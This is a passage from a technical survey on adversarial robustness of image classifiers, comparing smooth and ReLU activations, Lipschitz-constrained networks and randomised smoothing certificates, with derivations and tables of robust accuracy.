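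Two further tests suggest that the kink in ReLU is one cause of its lower robust accuracy. SiLU also differs from ReLU in its response to negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues built an activation that, like ReLU, is zero for all negative inputs but is smooth elsewhere. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, whose slope is continuous only when its parameter is 1. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% with the parameter at 1 to 33.2% at 2, while a variant whose slope is continuous at every parameter value lost only half a percentage point.

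The smoothness constant does not explain the ranking. The activation that reached 40.3% has a trainable parameter equal to its largest second derivative, and Xie and colleagues initialized that parameter at 400. Softplus did worse, although its largest second derivative is only 2.5.

On CIFAR10, Xie and colleagues found that softplus improved a ResNet-18 by 2.3 points but that SiLU and ELU made it worse, even on the training data. Later work only partly confirmed the benefit of smooth activations. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) confirmed that softplus helps ResNet-18 and suggested that small networks gain the most. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), SiLU added 0.8 points on CIFAR10 and 1.13 with extra unlabelled data, but other smooth activations showed no consistent gain.

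*Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that plain SiLU offered little advantage, but smooth activations with trainable shapes often beat ReLU. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) compared fixed activations again. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The ImageNet row uses PGD and the smaller budget, while the CIFAR10 rows use AutoAttack and a budget of about 8/255.

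| Study | Network and data | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 33.0 | 42.3 |
| *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* | ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* | ResNet-18, CIFAR10 with extra data | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 51.4 | 48.1 |

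Training settings account for some of the disagreement. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared activations across network sizes and three data sets, using the best weight decay for each activation. Under basic adversarial training, ReLU matched or beat the smooth activations in most cases. SiLU did better than ReLU on CIFAR10 with longer training, TRADES and weight averaging. *Robust Principles* (2023) found clear gains from SiLU and GELU, another smooth activation, in ResNet-50. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) ranked ReLU first among eleven activations, but tested them only with the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack.

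Yu and colleagues varied the largest second derivative of three families of smooth activations from 1 to 50. Robust accuracy peaked when this value was between 4 and 10 for both network architectures, both data sets and all three training methods they tried. Their best activation reached 54.8% on CIFAR10 at a value of 7, compared with 51.4% for ReLU. Each result comes from a single training run.

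They explain the peak by saying that too little curvature limits what the network can express and too much makes the loss sharp. The first half cannot be right for the families they use. A softplus with parameter $\beta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\log(1+e^{\beta u})}\beta=\frac1\beta\,\log\big(1+e^{(\beta u)}\big),$$

so changing $\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying one layer's weights and biases by $\beta$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $\beta$. The same holds for their other two families. Networks with different values can therefore compute exactly the same functions, with the same $L_{xx}$. What changes is where training starts, how weight decay acts and how far each step moves the function. Their measurements of sharpness also come from networks without adversarial training.

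### Networks with small Lipschitz constants

Networks built from layers with Lipschitz constant 1, such as LipNeXt, have a constant of at most 1 at any depth. A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 and leaves every prediction unchanged. It also divides the margins by 1,000, so the certified radius stays the same. It is hard to keep the margins large while the constant is small.

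Wang and colleagues cite an unconstrained wide residual network with a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR10, about 14 points higher than LipNeXt and 2.5 points higher than the larger LipNeXt trained with generated data.

Lipschitz constraints reduce accuracy more in transformers. When Newhouse and colleagues capped the weight matrices tightly enough to keep the Lipschitz bound below 10, accuracy on internet text was about half that of the unconstrained baseline. On the much easier task of modelling Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Training with Muon instead of the common optimiser AdamW gave equal performance at a lower Lipschitz bound. Muon's updates have a fixed spectral norm, so a single step can raise a weight matrix's norm by at most a known amount, and a small correction keeps it under the cap. The models trained without layer normalisation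 or other common stabilisers.

Penalising the Lipschitz constant can work much worse than fixing it. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies text classifiers against inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Its networks with a built-in constant of 1 did better than those trained with a penalty. The penalised networks either gave nearly the same answer for every text, with 55.7% clean accuracy on a sentiment data set, or had a verified accuracy close to zero.

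### Randomised smoothing

Averaging can make any network smooth in its input. Let $h(x)$ be an output between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a class, and let $Z$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Randomised smoothing replaces $h$ with its average over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+\sigma Z)],$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. Moving $x$ shifts the Gaussian density under the integral, so one can differentiate the density instead of $h$. For a unit vector $v$, let $Z_v=\langle v,Z\rangle$, which is again a standard Gaussian number. The slope and curvature of $g$ along $v$ are

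$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\,[h(x+\sigma Z)\,Z_v]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,[h(x+\sigma Z)\,(Z_v^2-1)].$$

Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the slope is largest if $h=1$ wherever $Z_v>0$ and $h=0$ elsewhere. The expectation is then $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. The curvature is largest if $h=1$ exactly where $|Z_v|>1$, which gives $2e^{-1/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.484$. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the same limits with a minus sign. Whatever the base network,

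$$\|\nabla g(x)\|\le\frac{0.40}\sigma,\qquad\|\nabla^2g(x)\|\le\frac{0.49}{\sigma^2},$$

with the second constant rounded up from 0.484. At $\sigma=0.25$ the unrounded limits are 1.6 and 7.7. They do not depend on the depth, the weights or the number of input coordinates, and they hold even if $h$ jumps.

The slope limit gives a certificate. If the smoothed probability of a class is 0.99, it stays above 1/2, and the prediction does not change, for every perturbation shorter than $0.49\,\sigma/0.399=1.23\,\sigma$. Using the value of $g$ gives a larger radius. Let $q(p)$ be the number that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability $p$. Among all $h$ with average $p$, the steepest slope comes from setting $h=1$ where $Z_v>-q(p)$, and it equals the Gaussian density at $q(p)$ divided by $\sigma$. So $q(g(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and the certified radius is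 $\sigma\,q(g(x))$, which is $2.33\,\sigma$ when $g(x)=0.99$.

Nobody can compute $g$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling and holds only with a chosen probability. If all $n$ noisy copies of an image receive the same label, then with 99.9% confidence the true probability of that label is at least $0.001^{1/n}$.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on the probability | Certified radius |
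|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\,\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\,\sigma$ |

Each copy takes a forward pass, so the last row needs 100,000 passes for one image, and these are the best possible outcomes.

Larger noise certifies larger radii but destroys detail. If the base network assigns a class only to an interval narrower than $1.35\,\sigma$ along one direction, the smoothed probability of that class never reaches 1/2 along that direction, and the class disappears from the predictions. In many dimensions the noise is also much longer than the perturbations it guards against. For a CIFAR10 image and $\sigma=0.25$, the noise has a typical length of 13.9, while the largest radius in the table is 0.95. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of length 1.74, so certifying it this way requires a base network that recognises images under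 noise with $\sigma$ of at least 0.46, almost half the range of a pixel.

Smoothing also makes the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues work for ReLU networks if the loss is $1-g$, where $g$ is the smoothed probability of the correct class. Any penalty $\gamma$ above $0.484/\sigma^2$ makes the inner problem strongly concave. The worst perturbation is then shorter than $(0.399/0.484)\sigma = 0.82\sigma$, or 0.21 at $\sigma=0.25$. Cross-entropy is harder to handle because it takes the logarithm of $g$, and the logarithm's slope is unbounded near zero.

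The attack would also have to estimate the gradient from samples. With $n$ samples and $h$ close to 1, the formula for the slope gives an error of typical length $\sqrt{d/n}/\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. For a CIFAR10 image with $\sigma=0.25$ and 1,000 samples, the error is about 7, while the true gradient is never longer than 1.6. Averaging the base network's gradients is often less noisy.

Adding noise to the input does not bound $L_{\theta\theta}$. Averaging a loss between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise on the weights, with standard deviation $\sigma$, would bound it by $0.484/\sigma^2$, but training would then minimise the averaged loss instead of the original one. EntropySGD uses a related average.
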